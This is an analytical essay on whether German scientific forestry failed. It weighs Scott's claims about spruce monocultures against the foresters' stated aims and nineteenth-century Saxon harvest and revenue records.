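# Did German scientific forestry fail at its own objective, or only at values it never stated?

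## What is the dispute about German scientific forestry?

Scientific forestry is the management of woodland by measurement and calculation so that it yields a predictable amount of wood each year. Officials and foresters in the German states developed its methods between about 1765 and 1800, largely in Prussia and Saxony. Over the following century, they and their successors turned many mixed and worn-out forests into plantations of Norway spruce or Scots pine, with each block a single species and age. Foresters in France, the United States and British India adopted the German model. People still disagree about whether it worked, partly because they mean different things by "worked".

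### From wood shortage to spruce

German forestry grew out of a fear of running out of wood. According to Bernhard Fernow's *A Brief History of Forestry* (1911), every forest ordinance of the early modern period opened with complaints of devastation, followed by predictions of a timber famine. Coal was little used as a substitute before 1780, and wood was so bulky that it could be moved only by river, so a town could run short while trees stood unused a few valleys away. Princes first tried to reduce wood use. Saxony ordered people to build their houses of stone in 1560, Königsberg set a wood ration per head in 1702, and some ordinances even forbade innkeepers to hang out green branches as a sign. Prices still kept rising, and in the first half of the eighteenth century they doubled, trebled and in places quadrupled. Nobody could say how bad the shortage was, because nobody knew how much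 wood the forests held or how fast it grew.

The princes also wanted revenue from their forests, which made up a good part of their estates. The officials who ran those estates had studied "cameral science", the German discipline of state finance and administration. They saw a forest whose yield they could not forecast as a gap in the budget.

Foresters used to forecast the harvest by dividing a forest into as many plots as the trees took years to grow and cutting one plot a year. Plots of equal size do not hold equal amounts of wood, so in 1741 an official in Göttingen named Jacobi made the plots on poor soil larger. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a Saxon forest inspector, counted the trees. According to Fernow, who dates the method to 1756, Beckmann ran twine around an area and had his men drive a coloured peg into every tree, with one colour for each class of thickness. He used the leftover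 pegs to work out the number of trees in each class, then multiplied that number by the volume of a sample tree. Carl Christoph Oettelt, who surveyed the Weimar forests in 1760, calculated the volume of a conifer's trunk by treating it as a cone. The first tables predicting how much wood a forest would hold at successive ages appeared in 1787 and 1788.

Administrators soon applied these methods on a large scale, though not always carefully. By 1790 an official named von Wedell had put 800,000 acres of Silesia under a working plan. Another 500,000 acres of Prussia were put under a different plan, "probably very superficially" in Fernow's opinion. In 1770 Frederick the Great decided that his pine forests should grow for seventy years between fellings. Von Kropff, whom he put in charge, thought this too short and doubled it by splitting each district into two blocks and cutting them alternately.

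Planting conifers was the other half of the change. A Nuremberg seed dealer had sown them as early as 1368, but extensive reforestation began only in the middle of the eighteenth century, and much of it was on land that had little forest left. Prussian foresters, for instance, scattered pine cones over sandy wastes and let the sun open them. Not all the early foresters wanted pure stands. Oettelt, the best mathematician among them, objected to weeding birch out of young spruce because "nature prefers variety", although others had noticed the birches whipping the tips off the spruces. By 1790, foresters in the beech forests of western Germany had perfected a method that needed no planting. They felled the old trees in stages so that seedlings could come up in their shade.

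Spruce became the main tree of German scientific forestry. According to James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), foresters first saw it as a crop for restoring overcut mixed woods, but the first planting was so profitable that few people bothered to return to a mixture. The old forests had been about three-quarters broadleaved. By the end of the nineteenth century, conifers dominated the forests that replaced them, often to the exclusion of all other trees.

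### The forester's terms, in one example

A *stand* is a patch of forest that foresters manage as one unit, often of a single species and age. The *rotation* is the number of years from planting a stand to its final felling, commonly about 80 for spruce in Saxony. The *increment* is the volume of wood a stand adds in a year, and the *growing stock* is all the wood standing in a forest at a given moment. *Site class* is a grade for how well a piece of land grows a given species, and a *yield table* predicts the volume of a stand from its species, age and site class. A yield table for spruce might look like this (the figures are invented, though of a plausible size, and leave out any wood taken in earlier thinnings):

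| Age of stand | Better site: height | Better site: wood per hectare | Poorer site: height | Poorer site: wood per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 16 m | 280 m³ | 13 m | 200 m³ |
| 60 years | 24 m | 480 m³ | 20 m | 370 m³ |
| 80 years | 29 m | 640 m³ | 25 m | 510 m³ |

An 80-hectare forest on the better site might have one hectare at each age from 1 to 80. Every year the forester fells the oldest hectare, sells 640 cubic metres of wood and replants. Between the ages of 60 and 80, a stand on this site grows from 480 to 640 cubic metres per hectare, or 8 cubic metres per hectare a year. A shortcut for estimating the growing stock goes back to Oettelt, who valued a whole forest by multiplying the price of one acre of mature wood by half the acreage. Here it gives 640 × 40, or 25,600 cubic metres.

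As long as each new hectare grows like the last, the forest can supply 640 cubic metres a year indefinitely. This is *sustained yield*, the rule that a forest must be able to supply at least as much wood later as it does now. The idea is older than the tables. Historians usually date the German word for it, *Nachhaltigkeit*, to Hans Carl von Carlowitz's 1713 forestry manual, though *The Invention of Sustainability* (2011) traces the term to the 1650s.

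Site class matters most to the dispute. Foresters judge it from the height of the trees at a known age. If the first crop of spruce on a hectare stood 16 metres tall at age 40 and the second stands only 13, the site has dropped one class. The forester should then expect 510 cubic metres at felling instead of 640. This loss, about a fifth of the volume, can be detected forty years before the trees are cut.

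### What Scott claims

Scott was a political scientist, and his book is about why large state schemes go wrong, such as Soviet collective farms, forced villages in Tanzania and the planned city of Brasília. He opens with forestry to introduce a pattern he later describes in schemes involving people, in which an administration measures the one thing it cares about and then remakes the world to fit the measurement. Within a few pages he makes several judgments about how forestry turned out, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

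In the short run, he writes, the experiment was "a resounding success", and his short run is a long one, since a single crop might take eighty years to mature. The new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply, raised the return on forest land and shortened the rotation. This is a claim about felling records and account books. To check it one needs figures from before and after the change, and Scott gives none. (The endnote he attaches to it is about how many foresters' working lives three rotations would take.)

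Scott also calls the single-species forest "a disaster for peasants", who lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicines. Timber statistics cannot confirm or refute this, because a plantation could produce all the timber its planners hoped for and still provide no acorns for pigs. Testing the claim requires evidence from the villages about what people had taken from the woods, what they could still take afterwards, and what they paid to replace the rest. The size of the loss is hard to judge from Scott's account, because he also says that neighbours typically went on grazing animals, gathering firewood and making charcoal in forests too large to police.

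The verdict most readers remember is Scott's claim that the simplified forest eventually failed even at "the production of wood fiber", its one purpose. He describes two kinds of damage. The first is slower growth. In a passage he takes from the forester Richard Plochmann, spruce planted after spruce fell by one or two site classes, a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. The second is destruction, since storms and insects do more harm where all the trees are the same species and age. These claims need separate tests, because a forest could grow as well as ever and still blow down. The claim about growth can be tested by comparing the heights of successive crops on the same ground. Testing the claim about destruction requires records of *calamity felling*, the unplanned cutting of trees that storm, snow, insects or drought have killed or thrown, and some indication of the prices that wood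 sold for.

Even if the 20 to 30 percent loss is right, it doesn't show that spruce yielded less than the forest it replaced. In the invented table, dropping a site class cuts the harvest from 640 cubic metres to 510. If the overcut mixed forest that stood there before the spruce had been yielding 300, the second spruce crop would still be far better than what it replaced. The example doesn't show whether that crop would also yield less than a well-managed mixed forest, which is probably the comparison a forester choosing what to plant today would care about. But Scott quotes the foresters' goal as the "greatest possible constant volume of wood". If they meant "constant" literally, a second crop that yields a fifth less than the first is a failure of some kind, however poor the old forest was.

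Scott tells all this as one story because he thinks the things the foresters left out of their calculations (fungi, dead wood, insects, birds) had kept the soil productive, so neglecting them later reduced the timber yield. This may well be true of the soil, but it cannot cover everything he lists as lost, such as medicinal herbs, which do not make spruce grow. Some of what the peasants did in the forest was also bad for the trees, so protecting the villagers' uses sometimes conflicted with protecting the wood supply. Fernow ranks cattle grazing and the removal of litter from the forest floor as more harmful to the old woods than felling, and Scott himself names missing litter as a major cause of poor soil.

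Scott makes a different accusation in his endnotes than in most of his main text. In the text, he writes that the state "typically ignored" the many things people did in the forest besides cutting timber. In a note, he reports an objection from Ramachandra Guha, a historian of Indian forests, that "ignore" is the wrong verb because states usually tried to control or stamp out the practices that got in their way. The difference matters because an official who never learns that a village depends on a wood has made a mistake, while one who knows it and fences the wood off may simply have decided in someone else's favour. In another note, Scott mentions a debate within German forestry in which Karl Gayer (Scott spells him Geyer) argued for mixed forests and natural regeneration, and lost because the other side's short-run results looked so good. Scott also concedes in a note that the same kind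 of calculation could have served some other end, such as game or grazing.

Scott titles the passage "A Parable" and says that he is using forestry "as a metaphor" for the way powerful institutions see the world. He also says that the perfectly uniform forest "was not and could not ever be realized in practice". Hills, fires, storms, insects and trespassers interfered, so the plan only partly shaped the woods that grew. It would therefore be rash to attribute everything that later went wrong or right in German forests to the plan. Still, a production loss of 20 to 30 percent is a factual claim that should be checked, even though it appears in a parable.

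### What happens in the retelling

Other people's retellings omit most of these distinctions. The blogger Scott Alexander opens *Book Review: Seeing Like A State* (2017), on Slate Star Codex Abridged, with a two-paragraph version. In it, rationalists clear all the forests and plant spruce in a grid, and "this went poorly." The peasant villages collapse economically, disease and fire spread through the identical trees, and "after a generation" the spruces grow stunted.

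Alexander's account leaves out the profitable first crop, which lasted eighty years. It adds the collapse of the villages, or at least makes the harm much worse than Scott's "disaster". It also presents fire as a result of planting one species, whereas Scott describes it as a hazard that hampered the foresters' plans. Alexander later suggests that an intact forest might have been more productive than the grid and merely harder to tax, but Scott calls the new forests "prodigious producers" of their one commodity. Alexander jokes that "for some reason, everyone involved got promoted". The first crop largely explains the promotions, since on Scott's telling the foresters' employers wanted wood and money and got both for the length of several careers.

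### Three readings

Someone who calls German scientific forestry a failure could mean any of the following:

1. The foresters failed at their stated objective. The forests stopped delivering the steady wood and income for which the states had planted them.
2. The foresters met their stated objective, and in doing so damaged things it left out, such as soil, wildlife or village livelihoods.
3. The foresters met their stated objective by overruling people who had spoken up for other uses of the forest.

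Only the claim that the forests stopped delivering depends on how the trees grew and what they earned. A person who thinks the peasants were robbed can accept every favourable yield figure in the Saxon archives, and a collapse in spruce yields would not show that anyone had wronged the peasants. Whether damage went unnoticed or objections were overruled depends on who knew, who complained, and what the administration did with the complaint.

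The readings can also be true together, or true at different times. A stand planted in 1820 and felled in 1900 might have made its owner a good profit, deprived the next village of its pasture despite the villagers' protests, and left soil on which the next spruces grew badly. An inspector in 1900 could have consulted the accounts for the first crop and the petitions, but he could not yet have known that the second crop would grow badly, because it was still seedlings.

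## What were the foresters trying to achieve?

German foresters always had several objectives. Their employers expected them to raise revenue for the treasury, supply workshops and households with wood, grow as much wood as the land could support, and leave enough for future generations. These aims were compatible often enough that an official could probably spend a whole career without choosing between them. But they could also conflict, so a forest that met one aim could fail to meet another.

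### Money for the treasury, cheap wood for the trades

Prussia put its state forests under the finance minister. The Prussian official von Hagen explained the system in *Die forstlichen Verhältnisse Preußens* (1867), written for colleagues in the territories Prussia had just gained. Each of the 357 forest districts had one budget in wood and another in money. The head forester ran the district and kept the wood accounts, but he had no right to handle the cash, which a separate cashier took in and paid out. The audit chamber that checked the rest of the state's books also checked the forests'. Von Hagen listed sustained yield first among the general principles of management, ahead of the choice of species and the length of the rotation.

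A district with one budget for wood and another for money can meet one and miss the other. If the price of wood doubles over a few decades, the district can fell 25% less wood than before and still send Berlin 50% more money. That would satisfy the finance minister but not an ironmaster who needed charcoal.

Above all, the early administrators wanted a regular supply of timber, which suited both the treasury and wood users. Cameral teaching prized self-sufficiency, so a regular long-term flow of timber became the chief concern of forest policy, according to Viitala (2016) in *The emergence and early development of forest resource economic thought*.

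But they wanted different prices. An older theory held that state forestry existed to serve the trades that burned, sawed and built with wood, not as a business in its own right, and that any profit should appear in those trades' accounts instead of the forest's. This description comes from an opponent of the theory, Gustav Heyer, who ran the Prussian forest academy at Münden, in *Die Methoden der forstlichen Rentabilitätsrechnung* (1871). Fernow supports his description, reporting that governments thought it right to keep wood from the state forests cheap because industry needed it. Selling at auction became the rule only later, Fernow adds, when the forest's own profit had come to seem a proper aim.

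Heyer found the results absurd. Foresters who believed the theory would spend any amount on planting, even when they could foresee that the crop would never repay the cost, yet they often neglected the roads that would have raised the forest's income straight away. He saw men carefully pruning young trees so that their grandchildren would have timber without knots, while others in the same woods felled the mature trees with an outdated saw. Heyer meant this as ridicule, but it is good evidence, and better for coming from a critic, that these foresters were not simply maximising revenue, since they knowingly planted at a loss for their grandchildren.

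### The largest harvest that could be repeated

Georg Ludwig Hartig, who took charge of Prussia's forests in 1811, wrote the most famous statement of forestry's purpose. In a 1790s manual on estimating forest yields, he said that later generations must be able to draw at least as much benefit from the forest as the present one does. Although "benefit" could include much besides wood, Hartig's method for applying the rule counted only wood.

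In the procedure Fernow describes, the forester surveyed the forest, divided it and drew up yield tables. He fixed a rotation and split it into periods, eventually of twenty years each. Then he assigned every stand to the period in which it would be felled, moving stands between periods until each period would yield roughly the same volume. Because wood use was rising, Hartig thought it desirable for later periods to get somewhat more. He therefore treated equality between generations as a minimum.

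Hartig's rule requires only that the amount of wood a forest yields not fall, so a forest that always yields almost nothing satisfies it. The phrase Scott quotes, the "greatest possible constant volume of wood", adds the requirement that the yield be as large as possible. Foresters needed a separate calculation for each requirement.

To get the *greatest* volume, they looked for the age at which a stand's average yearly growth is highest. By 1799, a forester named Seutter had worked out that this is the age to fell at. On the better site in the earlier invented table, this average is 7 cubic metres per hectare at age 40 and 8 at both 60 and 80. The peak lies between 60 and 80, and felling much earlier or much later wastes growing space.

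To keep the volume *constant*, they needed a forest with the same area at every age, which they called a "normal forest". Real forests had too many old trees or too many young ones, and Carl Heyer, Gustav's father, devised a rule for correcting this gradually:

yearly felling = yearly increment + (actual growing stock − normal growing stock) ÷ years allowed for the correction

The 80-hectare forest in the earlier example has a normal growing stock of 25,600 cubic metres and an increment of 640 a year. If it holds 30,000 cubic metres and the forester allows forty years to remove the surplus, he may fell 640 + 110, or 750 cubic metres a year. If it holds less than the normal stock, he must fell less than the forest grows. Fernow thought this the most rational method anyone had devised, and noted that only Austria and Baden used anything like it.

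Heinrich Cotta, who began organising Saxony's forests the year Hartig went to Berlin, cared less than Hartig about equalising volumes. He came to divide the forest mainly by area and thought orderly felling more important than an exact forecast. In a preface available in English as *Cotta's Preface* (2016), he also adds a condition that Hartig's rule, as quoted, leaves implicit: the good forester "takes the highest yield from the forest without deteriorating the soil". He describes cut-over land where the "grandsons" of the old giant trees show signs of dying before they reach a quarter of their forebears' volume, and says that no skill can bring back the former forest once the soil has lost its fertility.

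Cotta's condition made the soil part of the objective, and he founded the Saxon system, so it is harder to argue that the objective left the soil out. He was blaming careless use in general, not the repeated planting of spruce, so the passage doesn't show that he foresaw the later trouble. But if Saxon spruce did exhaust the soil, the foresters failed by a standard that one of their own founders had written down.

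The planners also did not fully provide for the future. Hartig's plan covered only one rotation. A stand that the forester felled and replanted in the first twenty years would not be ready again until after the plan had ended, so the plan left out the second crop's harvest. Hartig could show that his successors would receive equal shares of the trees already growing, but he had to assume that the next trees would grow equally well. Later planners looked even less far ahead. After 1816 Cotta drew up felling and planting plans only for the coming decade, and by the early twentieth century Prussia was revising its yield calculations every six years. Frequent revision gives a forester who remeasures his stands a chance to notice that the young ones are short for their age, but he still has to decide whether to do anything about it.

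### The quarrel over interest

None of the aims described so far treats a harvest as worth less because it is far in the future. Two German professors challenged this in the 1820s. Wilhelm Pfeil argued that forestry should seek the greatest net return from the soil instead of the greatest quantity of useful wood, and Johann Christian Hundeshagen showed how to compare the costs of growing a forest with its income. Pfeil later turned against his own proposal. Practising foresters took little notice of either man until the end of the 1850s, when Max Pressler took up their ideas.

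Pressler was a former engineer who taught at Tharandt, the Saxon forest academy that had grown out of Cotta's private school. He had learned his forestry from a mathematics textbook. Heyer, who sided with Pressler, says that a meeting of eminent forest officials issued a protest against Pressler's theses without giving reasons. Pressler answered with pamphlets and a great many newspaper articles, and by 1871 almost every forester in Germany had an opinion on the matter.

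The two camps disagreed about what to count as a cost of keeping a forest. *Forest rent* is the yearly income of the whole forest minus the yearly expenses. *Soil rent* is what remains after also subtracting interest on the capital tied up in the forest, which is mostly the trees. An owner who leaves a stand growing for another twenty years gives up the interest he could have earned by selling it now and lending out the proceeds. Pressler wanted foresters to count that lost interest as a cost.

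The 80-hectare forest shows how much difference this makes. The example ignores wages and planting costs, and assumes that wood from 60-year-old trees sells for 10 marks a cubic metre and the thicker wood from 80-year-old trees for 10.50. Oettelt's shortcut gives a rough value for the standing timber.

| Rotation | Wood felled each year | Yearly income (forest rent) | Value of standing timber | Income left after 2 percent interest on the timber |
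|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 640 m³ | 6,400 marks | 192,000 marks | 2,560 marks |
| 80 years | 640 m³ | 6,720 marks | 268,800 marks | 1,344 marks |

A manager who wants the highest forest rent fells at 80 years and earns 320 marks more each year than he would by felling at 60. For a manager who wants the highest soil rent, those 320 marks are too little, because earning them means keeping another 76,800 marks' worth of timber standing, a return of about 0.4 percent. He would sell the extra timber and fell at 60 years from then on.

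Foresters had spent half a century building up their growing stock, and land rent theory looked to many of them like advice to sell it off. They were right that the theory called for large changes. Möhring (2001) explains in *The German struggle between the 'Bodenreinertragslehre' (land rent theory) and 'Waldreinertragslehre'* that applying it meant shorter rotations and thinner stocking, and that it eventually conflicted with sustained yield.

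The defenders of forest rent had several replies. They derided elaborate interest calculations about a future nobody could predict, a reasonable worry when the results depended on prices eighty years away. They also claimed that in a normal forest, which has trees of every age, there is no waiting to charge interest for, because each year the forester fells one stand, pays for replanting out of the proceeds and has income left over. The American economist John Bates Clark, who had studied in Germany, used the same example in 1899 to argue that once such a forest exists "all waiting is over". Viitala sides with the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who called this an illusion. Every tree still takes eighty years to grow, and the mix of ages only hides the delay. The owner can also stop waiting at any time by selling the trees.

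Their best argument applied to forests owned by the state. A private investor may prefer money now, but a state, as Fernow put it in a 1902 textbook that Viitala quotes, "becomes the guardian of its future members" and should not favour the living merely because they are alive. This gives a government a reason to accept a low return, though it doesn't show that growing timber costs nothing. Many foresters settled on a special "forestry interest rate" below the rate used elsewhere, which they defended partly on the ground that land is safe and doesn't wear out. A less flattering explanation is that hardly any traditional forest would have looked profitable at the ordinary rate.

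By 1911 neither side had won the argument, but most of the forests were still managed according to the older view. Fernow reports that the state administrations went on without reference to financial theories, except in Saxony. From about 1860, officials there tried to set the rotation and the yearly felling by soil rent, "at least as a corrective". Johann Friedrich Judeich, the director at Tharandt, gave them a workable method. Foresters allotted an area for felling in each period, as Cotta had done, and then checked whether each stand was still gaining value fast enough to meet the required rate of interest. A stand that no longer met the rate was ready to fell.

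### What a smaller second harvest costs

The two camps would therefore judge a decline in the second crop very differently. Suppose a spruce stand has an 80-year rotation and the manager assumes 2 percent interest. One mark invested at that rate grows to 4.88 marks in eighty years, so a mark received in eighty years is worth 1 ÷ 4.88 today, or about 21 pfennigs. At the first felling, the whole second harvest is worth about a fifth as much as the first.

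If the second crop is a quarter smaller, the middle of Scott's range, the manager's loss in present value is about 5 percent of the first harvest, because the second harvest is worth only about a fifth as much as the first in present value. If every later crop is also a quarter smaller, the loss rises only to about 6.5 percent, because the third and later harvests add little present value. The loss on the second harvest alone is a little over 2 percent at 3 percent interest and 25 percent with no interest.

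A manager maximising soil rent could plant spruce knowing that it would damage the next crop, and still be right by his own standard. Suppose spruce brings in 100 at the first felling and 75 at each later one, while a gentler method brings in 94 every time. Discounted at 2 percent, the spruce is worth about 119 and the gentler method about 118, so he plants spruce. By the second felling the land has yielded 175 instead of 188, and the gap widens with every rotation.

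A manager bound to sustained yield could not make that choice. Hartig's rule forbids a drop from 100 to 75, even if the first crop sells for a good price.

An advocate of soil rent could fairly reply that if the spruce earns more than the 5 percent it costs, the owner can put that 5 percent in the bank at the first felling. After eighty years at 2 percent interest it will have grown to about 25 percent, just enough to buy the missing quarter of the second harvest at the old price. The next generation would then have less wood but more money, and would have lost nothing. This works only if the treasury leaves the money alone for eighty years, through wars and changes of government, if somebody has wood to sell at the end, and if money can make good the damage to the soil, which Cotta said it could not. If the state spends the proceeds as they come in, as treasuries tend to, the present value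 calculation is still correct, but nobody in the future receives the compensation.

Forest rent is harder to classify. Because it charges no interest, a manager using it to compare two permanent ways of running a forest gives distant harvests full weight, and he would reject the spruce in this example. But a single year's forest rent does not measure what the forest will yield later, and a forester can raise it immediately by felling twice as much. It protected later generations only because the people who used it also held to sustained yield. The treasury's wish for steady income had the same weakness, and rising prices could satisfy it even while the trees grew worse.

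Hartig's rule, Cotta's condition about the soil and the demand for a constant volume therefore all explicitly covered the future. Soil rent included future income too, but discounted it, which over eighty years removes most of its value. In most of Germany the stated objective was closer to the first three aims, so a lasting fall in growth of 20 to 30 percent, if it happened, would be a plain failure there. Saxony, where the forests were mostly spruce, is harder to judge because from 1860 its officials were also trying to follow soil rent, the only one of these aims that could be compatible with such a decline.

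| Aim | Observation that would show failure | Does a second crop smaller by a quarter count as failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income for the treasury | Net income falls or swings widely, after allowing for general inflation | Only if higher wood prices don't make up for it |
| Supply of trades and households | Shortages, or wood that reaches the market in gluts and gaps | Only if buyers can't get wood elsewhere |
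| Hartig's rule | A later generation draws less benefit from the forest than an earlier one | Yes, if benefit means wood |
| Greatest constant volume | The volume grown and felled per hectare falls from one crop to the next | Yes |
| Cotta's highest yield without harm to the soil | Trees of the same species are shorter at the same age than the last crop on the same ground | Yes, if the soil is the cause |
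| Highest forest rent | The yearly net income of the whole forest falls and stays down | Yes, unless prices rise to match |
| Highest soil rent | Land and timber together earn less than the chosen rate of interest | Not necessarily: at 2 percent it costs about a twentieth of the first harvest |

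## Did wood yields and revenue rise in the nineteenth century?

Wood yields and revenue both rose, and in Saxony they rose a great deal. The kingdom's state forests supplied one and a half times as much wood per acre in the 1890s as in 1817, and by 1900 their net revenue had risen more than fivefold. They also held more standing timber than in the 1840s, so the increase did not come from depleting the forest. The treasury, the timber trade and advocates of sustained yield could all have been pleased with these results. It is much harder to say how much of the increase was due to the foresters, and harder still to say how much was due to spruce.

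### The Saxon record

The main figures come from William Schlich's *Forestry in the United Kingdom* (1904). Schlich had run the forest service in India and was trying to persuade the British to plant trees. He chose Saxony as the model because he thought no other country had such complete records. His figures cover all 428,000 acres of Saxon state forest, most of it spruce in the hills, and give net income after all expenses. He gives the size of the cut for only two years, 1817 and 1893. Figures for three years in between come from Campbell Walker (1874), *Statement showing the actual extent of purely State Forest*, a table by a forest officer from Madras whose report on German forestry the New Zealand parliament printed.

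| Years | Net income (shillings per acre) | Wood cut (cubic feet per acre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1817–26 | 4.0 | 61 (in 1817) |
| 1827–36 | 4.2 | |
| 1837–46 | 4.7 | |
| 1847–56 | 6.8 | 60.4 (in 1854) |
| 1857–63 | 10.0 | 67.6 (in 1863) |
| 1864–73 | 14.8 | 72.5 (in 1870) |
| 1874–83 | 17.5 | |
| 1884–93 | 18.5 | 92 (in 1893) |
| 1900 | 22.5 | |

The two men may have counted branches and stumps differently, and units were also a problem. Campbell Walker found the 1870 cut given in two forms in a Saxon yearbook, which he converted to 89 and 72.5 cubic feet per English acre. He didn't explain the gap but kept the lower number, and he was probably right to do so. The higher one started from Saxon cubic feet, which were about a fifth smaller than English ones, and correcting for that reduces 89 to about 71.

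Cotta began reorganising the forests in 1811, but net income had barely changed by the 1840s, and the wood harvest was no larger in 1854 than in 1817. Net income then tripled in about 25 years, while the harvest rose by only a fifth. Higher prices, better wood or lower costs must therefore explain most of the increase in income.

Between the decade around 1870 and the decade around 1890, by contrast, income rose by 25 percent and the cut by roughly the same amount. Schlich reports that timber prices fell from about 1870 to 1888, as shipping improved, and then held steady until 1894. If Saxon prices followed the same course, the larger cut explains nearly all of the gain in income. Prices then climbed 18 percent by 1899, just before the last jump in Saxon income.

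Ending the comparison in 1900 slightly overstates the rise in net income. In *Die Elemente der Wertsmehrung in der Waldwirtschaft*, a study from about 1911 of why forests had become more valuable, the Württemberg forest official Victor Dieterich gives an average of 48.10 marks per hectare for 1895 to 1904, or about 19 shillings an acre. If that average is the end point, net income rose a little less than fivefold.

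### Price, quantity and cost

Saxon wood sold for 2.1 pence a cubic foot in 1817 and 4.5 pence in 1900, a rise of 114 percent. Net income per acre rose by 463 percent. Schlich attributes a quarter of the gain to price, because 114 is about a quarter of 463, and concludes that improved management was the main cause.

Schlich's arithmetic is wrong because price and quantity multiply, so their percentage increases don't add up to the increase in receipts. If a forest sells twice as much wood at twice the price, its receipts rise fourfold, or by 300 percent. Price and quantity have each risen by 100 percent, so by Schlich's method each accounts for a third of the gain, leaving a third unexplained. The correct method is to divide the rise in income by the rise in price. Net income rose 5.6-fold and price 2.14-fold, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

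We can use the size of the cut to break down that 2.6. Multiplying the amount of wood cut by its price gives receipts (at twelve pence to the shilling), and subtracting net income from receipts gives an estimate of costs.

| Per acre | About 1817 | About 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Wood cut | 61 cubic feet | 92 cubic feet |
| Receipts per cubic foot | 2.1 pence | 4.5 pence |
| Total receipts | 10.7 shillings | 34.5 shillings |
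| Net income | 4.0 shillings | 22.5 shillings |
| Costs | 6.7 shillings | 12.0 shillings |

The cut rose 1.5-fold, and the share of receipts left after costs rose from 37 percent to 65 percent, a factor of about 1.7. Multiplied together, these give roughly the factor of 2.6 needed. Most of the improvement in costs had probably come by the 1860s, since Saxon accounts for 1864 to 1868 show expenses taking only 29 percent of receipts.

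Even this split is rough, because it pairs a price for one year with an income averaged over ten, and a cut from 1893 with a price from 1900. More seriously, a higher price alone improves the ratio of costs to receipts. A forest with receipts of 10.7 shillings an acre and costs of 6.7 has a surplus of 4. If the price of wood rises to 4.5 pence and nothing else changes, receipts rise to 22.9 shillings and the surplus to 16.2, four times as much, even though management has not improved. If wages and other costs rise in proportion to the price of wood, the surplus is only 8.6 shillings.

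Higher wood prices alone could therefore explain between a quarter and two-thirds of the gain, depending on how costs would otherwise have changed. Schlich's estimate of a quarter is correct only if costs would have risen as fast as the price of wood.

There is also an error in the other direction, because "price" here means receipts divided by volume. It rises when a forest sells more building timber and less firewood, even if neither becomes more expensive. Some of the 114 percent may therefore be the foresters' doing. For this reason, Dieterich treats better wood and higher prices as separate causes. Using a method he admitted was not quite sound, he split the growth in net income from the 1850s to about 1900 into wood cut per hectare and net income per cubic metre. Wood cut per hectare contributed more in Saxony and Prussia, and net income per cubic metre contributed more in Württemberg.

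### Where the extra wood came from

The growing stock in the forests run by Saxon officials rose from 152 cubic metres per hectare in the late 1840s to 187 in the late 1880s. On balance, then, the officials were not raising the harvest by felling old trees faster than young ones replaced them, which a forester can do for decades.

Dieterich used such figures to work out how fast the forest was growing:

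yearly increment = wood cut in a year + yearly change in growing stock

Between about 1850 and the late 1890s, the annual cut rose by about 60 percent and the forest's growth by some 30 percent. Around 1850 the officials cut 2.5 percent of the standing timber each year, or about 3.8 cubic metres per hectare, and the stock rose by about 1 cubic metre per hectare a year, which implies growth of about 4.8. In the late 1890s they cut 3.2 percent of a larger stock, or about 6 cubic metres per hectare, and the stock rose by 0.2, which implies growth of about 6.2.

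The cut could rise faster than growth because the foresters had stopped saving. At mid-century they left about a fifth of each year's growth standing, and by the end of the century almost none. Roughly a third of the additional harvest came from this change and two-thirds from faster growth. Saving less can happen only once. The growing stock levelled off at just under 190 cubic metres in about 1880, and after that a bigger cut needed a forest that grew faster. (Dieterich offered his figures as a worked example, because the Saxon inventories pooled surveys of different districts made over ten years.)

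The foresters also increased the area they felled each year by more than a third between 1864–1873 and 1884–1893. Felling the whole forest would have taken 116 years at the earlier pace and 85 years at the later one. The normal rotation was supposed to be 80 years.

The historian Joachim Radkau has warned that German forestry's practice differed from its doctrine. In Saxony, for example, the age at which timber was felled in the 1860s differed by decades from the rotation given in the Saxon system's textbooks.

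The oldest age class shrank from 14 percent of the forest to 11, as would be expected with faster felling, but total stock still rose. Dieterich concluded that the remaining stands must have become fuller. Better stands had replaced some of the poorest ones and some of the treeless patches.

### The return on capital

Even a fivefold rise in income can leave a poor return on a valuable forest. Saxony valued its state forests at 1,156 marks a hectare in the decade around 1859 and at about 2,030 around 1899, according to Dieterich. Annual net income per hectare rose from 19.40 marks in the 1850s to 48.10 around 1900, so the cash return rose from a little under 2 percent to about 2.4 percent. Interest on Prussian state bonds fell from about 4 percent to about 3.5 over the same period, but the Saxon treasury could still have earned more by selling the forests and buying those bonds.

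That comparison leaves out the rise in the value of the forest itself, which came to about 1.4 percent a year. An owner who counted that rise as income did about as well as the bondholder. But he could spend the gain only by selling the land or cutting into the growing stock. The estimate of the gain is also only as reliable as the valuations.

*Schlich's Manual of Forestry* (1906) tells British landowners that it would be unreasonable to expect more than 2.5 percent from forestry, and recommends it as an investment at least as safe as government stock. Saxony's record against the aims that the German states had set themselves is strong on steady income, volume and forest rent. Its record on soil rent, Saxony's own later aim, is respectable only if one assumes a low interest rate.

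### How much of this did the foresters cause?

Schlich gave most of the credit to management, but Dieterich thought that forestry was probably not responsible for most of the rise in its income. Trade, industry and transport had boomed for decades, and he regarded much of the gain as a lucky inheritance from the nineteenth century. Dieterich is more convincing about revenue, because he was a forester with no professional reason to play down forestry's achievements, while Schlich was trying to win over a sceptical public.

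Fernow stresses the same outside changes, crediting railways, canals and coal with ending the old local wood shortages. Railways and coal also changed which wood was worth growing. Coal took over much of the market for firewood, while mines and growing towns needed pit props and building timber, which railways could carry from hills that rafts had never reached.

Spruce suited this new market very well. In the German Empire's survey of 1900, *Der Holzertrag der Forsten und Holzungen nach Staaten*, which covers forests under all types of ownership, timber made up about 75 percent of the wood cut in Saxony and between 53 and 55 percent in Prussia, Bavaria and Württemberg. The rest was firewood, excluding stumps and brushwood, which these figures leave out. The foresters deserve some credit for growing what people would later want to buy, but they were also lucky. The men who began planting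 had feared running out of fuel, and the trees paid so well partly because fuel was no longer the main use of wood.

Bigger harvests did not end the wood shortage on their own. Fernow estimates that wood consumption in Europe's importing countries was growing by 1.5 to 2 percent a year, while the Saxon harvest had grown by about half a percent a year since 1817. By the early twentieth century, according to Schlich's figures, Germany was importing 4.6 million tons more timber a year than it exported, and only Britain imported more. Scott's claim that the new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply is probably right about yield per acre, but Germans needed coal and foreign timber to use as much energy and wood as they did.

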